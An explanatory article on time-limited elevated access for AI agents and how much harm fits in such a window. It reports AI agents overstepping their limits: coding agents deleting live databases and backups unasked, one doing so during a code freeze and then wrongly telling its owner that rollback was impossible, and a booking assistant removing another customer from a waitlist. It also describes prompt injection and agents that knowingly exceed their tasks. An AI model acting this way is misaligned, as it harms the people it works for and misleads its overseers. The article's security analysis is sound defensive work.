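# How much harm an AI agent can cause during a brief window of elevated access

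## What is a brief window of elevated access, and what is it meant to prevent?

Elevated access is permission to reach networks, data or functions beyond what a person or program ordinarily has, and many organisations grant it for only minutes or hours at a time. Suppose a shop's database stops accepting orders. The shop runs an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an account. The agent can ordinarily read only the database's error log, but it has to change the database to repair the fault, so the shop gives it administrator rights for a 30-minute access window. When the window ends, the rights lapse whether or not the repair has worked, and the shop relies on that lapse to limit what can go wrong.

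The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, describes agents as systems that can pursue underspecified objectives without continuous human intervention. Nobody writes out the agent's commands beforehand, so whoever approves the 30 minutes of access approves a goal ("get orders working again") and not a list of steps. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the repair in this example. But vendors already build tools for this kind of work. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* lists database maintenance among the uses of temporary access, and suggests that agents take on powerful roles only when a task needs them.

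### From request to expiry

Standing access, the older arrangement, stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. Badman and Kosinski (2026), in *What is just-in-time access?*, give the example of an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time. Standing access also tends to grow. In its advice on agent identities, Microsoft describes a team that sets up an agent with read-only rights, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and gives it broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

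Just-in-time access is permission that a system grants on request for a task and withdraws automatically after a set time. It is one way of applying the principle of least privilege. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Badman and Kosinski argue that "minimum" applies equally to how long the holder has access, although people usually take it to mean how much the holder can reach.

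Before any fault occurs, an administrator in Google Cloud's system writes an entitlement, which fixes who may request access, which roles they can receive, how long they can hold them, and whether they must give a reason or obtain approval. When the database fails, the agent files a request against that entitlement with a duration and a justification. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* is for 3,600 seconds, with the justification "Emergency service for outage". The system then checks that the request comes from the agent, which, as a program, presents a signed token or a certificate, whereas a person would typically confirm a login with a second factor.

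Approval comes next, and it can be strict or nearly absent. Google Cloud allows two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each. It also lets an organisation appoint another agent as the approver, for instance to check that the request matches an open repair ticket. Badman and Kosinski explain that automatic approval is common for programs because a person can often wait for a colleague to look at a request, but a program that makes thousands of requests a day cannot, so the system applies a written policy instead. Many systems send only the sensitive requests to a human, and keep an emergency route that grants access at once and raises an alert. The shop's grant at two in the morning may well end before any person considers it.

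The agent now receives a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system what its holder may do. Vault, a widely used program for managing credentials, can create a new database username and password for each request. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* notes that giving every client its own username also lets an auditor trace a questionable query to the program that ran it. Other systems keep the agent's existing account and temporarily add a role to it. For most deployments, Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on the role, token or approval, so that the organisation can still manage the agent across tasks.

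The agent then does its work while the system logs its actions. After 30 minutes, the system removes the role, changes the password or deletes the temporary account, and the agent can again only read the error log.

Thirty minutes is at the short end of what these products allow. Microsoft's tool for temporary roles lets administrators set the maximum activation between 1 and 24 hours. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* gives a maximum of seven days. A sample credential in HashiCorp's *Manage dynamic credential leases* has a lease of 768 hours, or 32 days, which the holder can renew up to a limit. All of these count as temporary access, but a 32-day credential has little in common with a 30-minute one except that both expire.

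### Permission and ability

A grant of access determines what the agent is permitted to do, but what it can do also depends on the environment it runs in and the state of the software it can reach.

Organisations often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what a program can affect. According to NIST's *Sandbox* entry, a sandboxed program usually cannot access the file system or the network. Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. A developer who lets a sandboxed agent reach the internet for an hour to download a software package has opened an access window by allowing egress, even without giving the agent administrator rights.

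Software also has flaws, which can let a program do things that nobody permitted. The *Advent Glossary* (2018), a leaflet from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch when someone first exploits it, though NIST's *zero day attack* entry emphasizes that the flaw was previously unknown. If the shop's database server has a vulnerability, the agent could do more in its 30 minutes than the role the administrator wrote into the entitlement allows.

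### How a window ends, and when it has really ended

Elevated access normally ends at an expiry time that the system sets at the start, so it ends even if no one notices that something is wrong.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it is set to expire. Google Cloud labels a grant "ended" if it runs its full course, "revoked" if an administrator cuts it short, and "withdrawn" if the requester gives it up early. It uses "expired" for a request that nobody approved in time. An agent that finishes the repair in six minutes can give up the remaining 24, and both Google Cloud and the six agencies recommend dropping elevated rights as soon as the task is done.

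The organisation can also shut down the agent itself. In guidance from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent's operations where necessary. But if the shop kills the program and leaves the password valid, anyone else who has a copy can still use it, which is why Microsoft wants a shutdown mechanism that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens". An agent that loses its credential, meanwhile, keeps running with whatever ordinary access it had before. Emergency revocation and shutdown also both require a person or monitoring program to spot trouble in time to act, which is hard in a 30-minute window at night.

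None of these endings takes effect instantly. The effective window is the period from the grant until the holder can no longer act, and it may be longer than the access window the organisation intended. HashiCorp promises only that database users become invalid "within a reasonable time" of expiry. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change usually takes two minutes to take effect everywhere, and potentially seven minutes or longer. For the shop, a two-minute delay would extend a 30-minute window to 32 minutes, and any estimate of harm has to use the longer figure.

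### Counting the harm

The total harm from a window has two parts:

total harm = harm done inside the effective window that nobody can undo + harm that continues afterwards through anything left behind

Suppose the agent deletes the table of orders during the repair, and the shop restores it from a backup made an hour earlier. This undoes most of the damage, but the shop permanently loses an hour of orders and the sales it missed during the outage. Those losses belong to the first part. If the agent instead sends the customers' home addresses to an outside server, the whole disclosure belongs to the first part, because a backup can't undo it. If the agent creates a second administrator account that is still there in the morning, the account may not have hurt anyone by the time the window closes. The harm it allows after that, for as long as it works, belongs to the second part.

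Some events fall into both categories. If leaked data includes a password for another system, the leak can't be undone, and anyone who has the password can use it to get into that system until someone changes it.

A time limit directly reduces only the harm an agent can do during the window. It may indirectly reduce harm after the window closes, because the agent has less time to set anything up. But if the agent creates a second account during the window, the expiry of the first credential doesn't affect that account.

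The harm an agent can do during the window is not always proportional to the window's length. Copying a very large database takes a while, so a shorter window could mean fewer records get out. But deleting a table may take only a second, in which case shortening the window from 30 minutes to five would not prevent it.

A time limit reliably reduces the number of hours in which the access exists. Suppose that the shop's database needs two half-hour repairs a month. Standing access would be open for 8,760 hours a year and just-in-time access for 12, a 730-fold reduction. This greatly reduces the risk of harm that could strike at any moment, but not of harm that arises from the repairs themselves, since they all happen during those 12 hours.

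### Where the harm comes from

Just-in-time access is especially well suited to protecting against an outsider who steals the credential. Badman and Kosinski report that 32% of the incidents that IBM's security team handled in the previous year involved the abuse of valid accounts, and that organisations take about 246 days to contain a breach that involves stolen or compromised credentials. A credential that expires after half an hour gives a thief far less time to use it. Most of the time there is no powerful credential to steal, and an old one no longer works. IBM sells products of this kind, and its figures cover breaches in general. They don't compare organisations that use short-lived credentials with those that don't, so they show how large the problem is but not how much of it a time limit removes. The reasoning is sound for a thief who arrives at a random hour, but weaker for one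 who is already inside the network and watching when the agent's credential appears.

An outsider may not need to steal an agent's credential to misuse its access. The joint guidance warns of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out with its own permissions. The time limit helps here only if the agent reads the planted text while its access is not elevated.

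The agent can also make a mistake. It might misread an ambiguous instruction, or take the live database for the test copy, and delete the wrong thing. The joint guidance gives the deletion of important data as an example of the damage that an erroneous decision could do. A time limit removes the agent's standing access, so it cannot wreck the database by accident while working on something else. The limit helps much less with mistakes made during the repair, when the agent's rights are at their greatest. A mistaken agent has no reason to prepare for the time after its access expires, but it can still carelessly leave something behind, such as a security setting that it switched off for the repair and forgot to switch back on.

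An agent may also knowingly exceed its task. "Knowingly" here means that the agent had the information that an action was outside what its user had asked for or allowed, and took the action anyway. It need not imply consciousness. The joint guidance gives a mild example in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. Checks at the start of a grant do little against such an agent, because both the request and the identity behind it are genuine. The agent also asked for the 30 minutes itself, so it can plan around the deadline and do first whatever matters most to its aim. Neither a thief with a stale password nor a blundering agent can plan this way.

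It can be hard to tell a mistake from a knowing overreach. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security response organisation, adds that the user had asked whether the agent could improve his place on the list, and that the agent described the removal as part of testing its capabilities. The Directorate treats the case as goal misalignment, meaning that the agent achieved what its user wanted in a way the user had not approved. One could also call it a careless test. Either way, only a place in a gym class was at stake, but the lost place counts as harm done during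 the window, however short the window might have been.

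## How much damage can be done in seconds, minutes or hours?

Criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first computer in a network to a second, according to the US security company CrowdStrike (2026). That is about the length of the shop's half-hour access window. An agent with an approved grant starts with access that an intruder has to obtain, so accidents involving automated systems and legitimate access are a closer comparison. Several of these accidents have done great damage in under an hour and a half.

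### How quickly intruders move

The 29-minute figure is CrowdStrike's average breakout time, which *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds* (IBTimes UK) defines as the time from an intruder's first access to a system until the first move to another one. The average covers criminal groups, not government spies. CrowdStrike describes it as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout it observed took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the thieves began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

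These times measure how quickly an intruder reaches a given stage of an attack, not how much damage the attack does. Breakout time ends when the intruder reaches a second machine, which may hold nothing valuable. The average breakout time leaves out intruders who stay on the first machine. A theft that starts after four minutes may still take hours to finish.

Criminals increasingly specialise, with one group breaking into a victim's systems and another carrying out the extortion. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, measures the time between the first group getting in and handing over access to the second. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

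A drop that large suggests that the criminals have changed their methods as well as their speed. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the group that breaks in often used to advertise its access on criminal forums. Now, in many cases, an automated process installs the partner's software as part of the original infection. The 22 seconds therefore reflects preparation the two groups completed before the intrusion began.

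The 22-second hand-off time also applies to only a minority of cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that 9% of investigations in 2025 involved such a hand-off, up from 4% in 2022. In one of the 2025 cases, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the extortion group's first hands-on activity. The group went on to destroy backups and lock the victim's systems. Those 70 minutes mattered more to the victim than the hand-off time because they were the last chance to prevent the damage.

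Both companies sell security services, so alarming numbers help their business. They also mostly see organisations that had reason to hire them, which probably tilts their samples towards capable intruders. Some intruders are also in no hurry. Mandiant's median time to detection rose to 14 days in 2025, largely because of spies and fraudulent employees who try to stay unnoticed. Still, both firms found that criminals had become much faster, even though they used different data and timed different intervals.

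CrowdStrike and Mandiant disagree somewhat about the part AI played. CrowdStrike links the shorter breakout times to AI, while Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures. So these figures are best read as speeds for people with good automation. They are a rough guide to how soon an agent might spread beyond the access it was given, but not to how long it would need to misuse that access.

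### The Slammer worm, 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The Slammer worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), using traffic that reached networks they were monitoring. They found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and think the true number was higher.

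*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a technical report by the same researchers, gives the worm's early doubling time as 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 65,000 after sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes. The real outbreak took longer because the worm clogged the networks it was using. Code Red (2001) doubled every 37 minutes, so the same sixteen doublings would take almost ten hours, which is enough time for an administrator to notice and do something.

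Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response. The blocking eased the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine long before the first filters went up.

Slammer did its damage by flooding networks with traffic, and had no code written to steal or destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, and data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many Bank of America customers could not withdraw money from its 13,000 cash machines, although the bank fully restored service within 48 hours, according to Avasant's *Slammer Worm*. The worm was fairly easy to remove because it stayed in memory rather than on disk. But a cleaned machine could catch it again without the patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Redmond Magazine's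 *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at 1 Billion* (2003) describes the trouble returning on Monday as office workers switched on their computers.

Mi2g, a London market intelligence firm, estimated that Slammer cost between $950 million and $1.2 billion in lost productivity over its first five days, as OODA Loop reported in *Counting the Cost of Slammer*. The firm put the cost of Code Red at about $2.6 billion. These amounts are rough, because nobody can measure worldwide lost productivity precisely within a week. If the comparison is right, Code Red did more than twice the damage while spreading about a hundred times more slowly. It also infected at least 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as researchers counted for Slammer.

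Slammer spread too fast for people to control, but the damage depended on what it did to the machines it reached. Moore and colleagues thought it would probably have done far more damage if it had carried a malicious payload or exploited a more widespread flaw.

### Knight Capital, 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a broker's own software lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The software used market access that Knight was entitled to have. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

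Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that passed customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, customer orders set off the old function. It no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept trading. The system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

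From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails naming the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its monitoring program also fell behind under the volume of trades and gave inaccurate reports. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

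The next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. The SEC's order later put the loss at more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the error.

Knight Capital recovered very little of its loss. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 148 stocks but undid some trades in only six of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Cancelling a trade is technically easy, but every trade has another party who bought or sold in good faith. The rules on which trades the exchanges could break made Knight's loss final. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, praised the rules' clarity and said they gave the market certainty, in a statement that appears in CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin.

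### CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024

CrowdStrike also caused a fast failure. Its security software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates on new threats. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks updates had caused it to approve this one.

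The Stack reported that over 8.5 million Windows systems were affected. Macs, Linux machines and computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes were not. Urgent Communications reported in *CrowdStrike blames crash on buggy security-content update* that the crashes caused trouble for travellers, hospital patients and businesses. CrowdStrike's review doesn't include a figure for its customers' losses.

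Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair the ones that had already crashed. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by the afternoon of 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete. The company had corrected the error in little more than an hour, but this recovery took ten days, and the working time lost in the meantime could not be regained.

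CrowdStrike's remedies mostly limit how far a bad update can spread. Customers could already delay new versions of the main program, but this type of update went out to everyone at once. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to let customers choose when and where to install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the 8.5 million machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before starting the next, the update would have crashed 85,000 computers, even if the company had taken the same 78 minutes to respond.

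### AI agents that deleted live databases

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been working in a test environment, met a problem with a credential, and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. No one had asked it to delete anything. The volume held both the live database and the backups.

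PocketOS had not opened an access window for this. The agent used a credential it found in an unrelated file. The company had created the credential to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete databases.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway, which hosted the database, still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

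Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the deleted data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The company keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not customers have set up their own. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

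Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower credentials existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane's post also overstates the permanent loss, because he wrote it before the recovery. He quotes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

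Two months earlier, a similar accident had hit DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, who publishes as alexeyondata, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, he began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a different website on the same infrastructure. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A mix-up over records on his old laptop led the agent to duplicate existing infrastructure and then to include the originals in its cleanup. By about 11 p.m. it had deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and every snapshot that Grigorev could see.

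Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev lost a day of service and now pays about 10% more for hosting, because he upgraded his support plan that night to get a faster answer. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

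Recovery has not always been this complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database of a personal web project in July 2026. Within about ten minutes, the agent mistook the live database for a disposable one and wiped all 22 tables. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and fill in the rest.

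In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software community SaaStr, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then wrongly told the owner that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*.

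Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the worst reported deletion, in which an agent wiped a finished television season from a production server, erasing months of work and preventing the show from airing.

All of these cases became public because someone wrote about them, often in anger. Owners who restored their data in an hour had less reason to post, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. They also appear to involve mistakes. Later sections discuss the different questions raised by the 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems.

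### Why the losses differ so much

Arranged from shortest to longest, the events show no steady rise in losses.

| Event | Duration | Reach | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | 9 seconds | One company's database and its backups | About three days without recent bookings, and much manual work | All data, after about three days |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 10 minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines | At least 75,000 machines | Roughly $1 billion in lost productivity | Bank of America's cash machines worked again within 48 hours |
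| Personal web project, July 2026 | About 10 minutes | 22 tables in one database | Small, plus the work of rebuilding | Most of the content |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 45 minutes | 397 million shares in 154 stocks | More than $460 million | Exchange undid some trades in six stocks |
| DataTalks.Club deletion, February 2026 | Within about an hour | One course platform and its visible snapshots | A day offline and a 10% higher hosting bill | Full database, after 24 hours |
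| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 78 minutes | Over 8.5 million Windows systems | Widespread disruption, no total from CrowdStrike | About 99% back online within ten days |

Slammer and the wiping of the web project each took about ten minutes, but Slammer did far more damage because it reached tens of thousands of machines, some of which banks and airlines depended on. It cost around a billion dollars. The agent that wiped the web project reached one database that mattered to very few people, and a hobbyist lost some evenings. The CrowdStrike update and the DataTalks.Club deletion also lasted about the same time as each other, but the update crashed millions of computers and the deletion took a single course platform offline.

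Much of the remaining difference comes from whether the damage could be undone. At PocketOS, the harm from the nine-second deletion depended on the backups. On Saturday, Crane believed he had permanently lost three months of bookings. By Monday he had them back, and the harm was limited to a few days of disruption. Knight closed its unwanted positions within a day but recovered hardly any of the money.

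Damage is also harder to reverse when the agent's access reaches the backups. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent had access to the backups that the owner could see, and these were lost along with the database. Both companies recovered only because the hosting provider held a copy that the agent's credentials could not reach. Kutscher reports that extortion groups now target backup systems so that victims cannot recover without paying, and Help Net Security describes a case in which intruders wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage.

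This is a handful of well-known events, with losses in different units and one with no total at all, so it does not support a statistical estimate. It does suggest a simple way to think about duration. Harm builds up at some rate until it has affected everything within reach:

harm after t minutes = rate × t, or everything within reach, whichever is smaller

Shortening the window of access reduces the harm only if the window closes before the harm reaches its maximum. This is true even if the harm accumulates unevenly. The total excludes any damage that someone can later repair.

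A 30-minute access limit would have made the most difference at Knight, assuming each of these events had begun when access was granted and stopped when it expired. Knight's error was still running after 45 minutes, so stopping it after 30 would have saved about $150 million if the loss built up evenly. The limit might also have spared many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, depending on how many received it in the first half-hour. It would have come about 20 minutes too late to help most of Slammer's victims or the web project. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so the limit would not have prevented any of it.

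## What can remain after the access has ended?

If the shop's agent creates a second administrator account during the repair, it could use that account to keep or regain access after its grant expires. This is an example of persistence. The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that defenders use as a shared vocabulary. ATT&CK defines persistence as access that survives restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

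A careless agent can leave behind the same things as the adversaries MITRE writes about, but what it leaves is probably easier to find because nobody tried to hide it.

### Accounts, credentials, settings and code

New accounts are the simplest thing that can remain. A defender compares the accounts that exist with a list of those that should exist and deletes the extras. The hard part is having an accurate list. Kutscher describes the same problem with machines. Investigators trace suspicious activity to a computer, then find that the organisation has no central record of what the computer is or who runs it.

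An intruder may instead add something to a legitimate account, such as a second key, a more powerful role or a newly registered device. The list of account names still looks correct, so the defender has to check what each account can do and which credentials it accepts. Changing the password may not be enough. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that intruders collect long-lived tokens, which often remain valid after the user logs out. The defender has to revoke these tokens separately, after finding out which legitimate programs depend on them.

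Altered settings and code are harder to find because no list of names will reveal them. MITRE's catalogue includes programs that start automatically with the computer and legitimate software that an intruder has modified. To find these changes, a defender must compare the system with a trusted copy. If there is no trusted copy, or there are too many differences to explain, it may be safer to erase the machine and rebuild it.

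Some footholds are on devices that few people watch, such as routers, gateways that let staff connect from home, and hypervisors, which run many virtual computers on one physical machine. Most of these devices cannot run ordinary detection software, and many have little room to store logs. Mandiant reports that footholds on hypervisors routinely survive standard clean-up and restarts. On network devices, some malicious software exists only in memory, so a restart can destroy the evidence of it. Defenders therefore have to decide how to collect evidence before they touch the device. An agent with an hour's access to maintain the network would reach equipment like this, though one repairing the shop's database might never do so.

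### Harm that needs no further access

An intruder who has copied a file can use it without returning. Kutscher found evidence of data theft in 40% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 37% the year before. The harm often comes later. In one campaign, criminals broke into companies' Oracle business software in August 2025 and sent extortion emails in September. Other thieves used stolen customer records to make convincing scam phone calls.

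An owner can change a stolen password but cannot undo the disclosure of a trade secret. Publication makes this worse, because even if a website takes the material down at the owner's request, the owner has no way of knowing how many people already have it.

Deleting backups can also cause harm long after the access has ended. Suppose the shop's agent runs short of disk space during the repair and deletes the old backups to make room. The shop reopens and everything appears to work. Six weeks later a disk fails, and the shop loses its records because the backups are gone.

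Ransomware groups encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. They delete backups to pressure victims to pay, though even victims who pay may not recover. According to Kutscher, preventing recovery has replaced data theft as these groups' main objective. They also attack the systems that control logins and the software that manages virtual machines.

Even backups that survive can be difficult to use. In one case Kutscher describes, the intruders could not alter the storage that held the backup data, so they deleted the configuration that connected it to the rest of the system. The victim needed lengthy help from the backup vendor before it could start recovering. In another case, ransomware encrypted the network logs along with most of the virtual servers, which made it much harder to work out what the intruders had stolen.

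### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Defenders can't remove the residue of an intrusion until they notice the intrusion. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Fourteen days is 672 times as long as the shop's access window. The true median for all intrusions is probably higher, because the data exclude those nobody has discovered. Dwell time also excludes the time it takes to remove the intruder after detection.

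The 14-day median combines intruders with very different dwell times. Ransomware criminals, who want to be paid soon, had a median of nine days. The median was 122 days for spies, who want to keep collecting information, and for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. A defender who plans around 14 days will be too slow for many of the criminals and will stop looking long before finding most of the spies.

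Kutscher gives the full distribution for 2025, which shows how many cases lie far from the median:

| Time to detection | All cases | Ransomware | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to six months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| More than six months | 11.6% | 3.7% | 12.9% |

Dwell time can be short even when the defence failed. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the criminals, usually through a ransom demand, and often after the damage was done.

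The median can also rise without any intruder getting better at hiding. Suppose there are nine intrusions, six by criminals, detected after 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 days, and three by spies, detected after 100, 120 and 400 days. The median is the fifth value, 12 days. If another long intrusion by a spy replaces the 4-day one, the median becomes 14 days. This kind of shift probably happened in 2025, when espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered. But it isn't the whole explanation, because the share of ransomware cases detected within a week also fell, from 56.5% to 48.1%.

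Some intruders can go undetected for longer than organisations keep logs of their activity. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder send commands to a machine. A suspected Chinese espionage group has used it on devices that lack detection software. According to Kutscher, intrusions involving BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days before detection, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Those logs would cover less than a quarter of an average intrusion when it was discovered, and even logs kept for 360 days would miss the first month.

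Without the early logs, investigators often cannot tell how the intruder got in, so they can't be confident they have closed that route. They also may not know what the intruder took. Mandiant warns that an organisation in this position may have to assume the worst when it tells customers about the breach.

The shop knows exactly when the agent's elevated access began and ended, and which account the agent used, so it has about half an hour of activity to review instead of a year. This helps only if the agent could not alter the logs and someone reads them before they are deleted. Mandiant has found intruders wiping logs to hide what they did, and recommends sending copies to central storage straight away.

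### The Exchange Online intrusion, 2023

In 2023, Chinese spies read the email of senior US officials using credentials they had forged. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, traces the intrusion to a key that Microsoft should have retired two years earlier.

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, which the email service accepts as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make a valid token for any account the key covers.

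Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand and infrequently. After a major outage in 2021 that Microsoft linked to this manual process, the company stopped replacing them. It had no automatic alert for aging keys that were still in use, so the email service was still accepting the 2016 key in 2023.

The key should still have worked only for consumer email, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too. The spies could therefore get into almost any Exchange Online account in the world. They were selective, and Microsoft eventually counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The spies downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

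The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. It noticed unusual activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day received alerts from a rule its own security team had written. The rule relied on detailed logs that the department paid extra for, and few if any of the other victims had bought them. Microsoft dated the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the spies had reached its data on 21 June, but later logs put the date at 6 June.

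On 24 June, Microsoft invalidated the key. The spies almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which persuaded Microsoft that they had lost access. The key should have stopped working in March 2021, but it worked for another 27 months.

The clean-up continued until 3 July. Microsoft cleared stored data that might have kept the forged tokens working, fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business mailboxes, and replaced other signing keys in case the spies had those too. Invalidating the key also helped the investigators, because no legitimate system was using it any more and every further attempt to use it had to come from the spies.

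Microsoft never established how the spies got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and the question was still open when the Board finished its review nine months later. Microsoft had said in a September 2023 post that a system crash had probably left the key in a file the spies could have reached. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the post until March 2024. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the spies had taken other keys.

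Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier intrusion, in which the same group was inside its corporate network between April and August 2021, but there is no direct evidence for this. If Microsoft is right, the spies lost access to the network about 21 months before they are known to have used the key.

Making each token expire after five minutes would not have stopped the spies, because anyone who can issue credentials can replace one that expires.

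The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore recommended that providers replace keys automatically and often, for example every month, so that a stolen key soon stops working. It also recommended that, where possible, they record every token they issue and reject any others, which would catch a forged token even if its signature were valid. To make thefts easier to trace, the Board wanted providers to keep the relevant logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

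This was a patient operation by human spies, so it is not evidence of what an AI agent would do in half an hour. But the lesson about expiry applies to any holder of such a key. It also applies to the shop, which could omit permission to create database users from the agent's temporary role if the repair doesn't need it.

### Ending access and restoring trust

Withdrawing access can take a single action, such as cancelling a password. Before the organisation can trust the system again, it has to find out what the holder changed, undo it, and check that nothing else remains.

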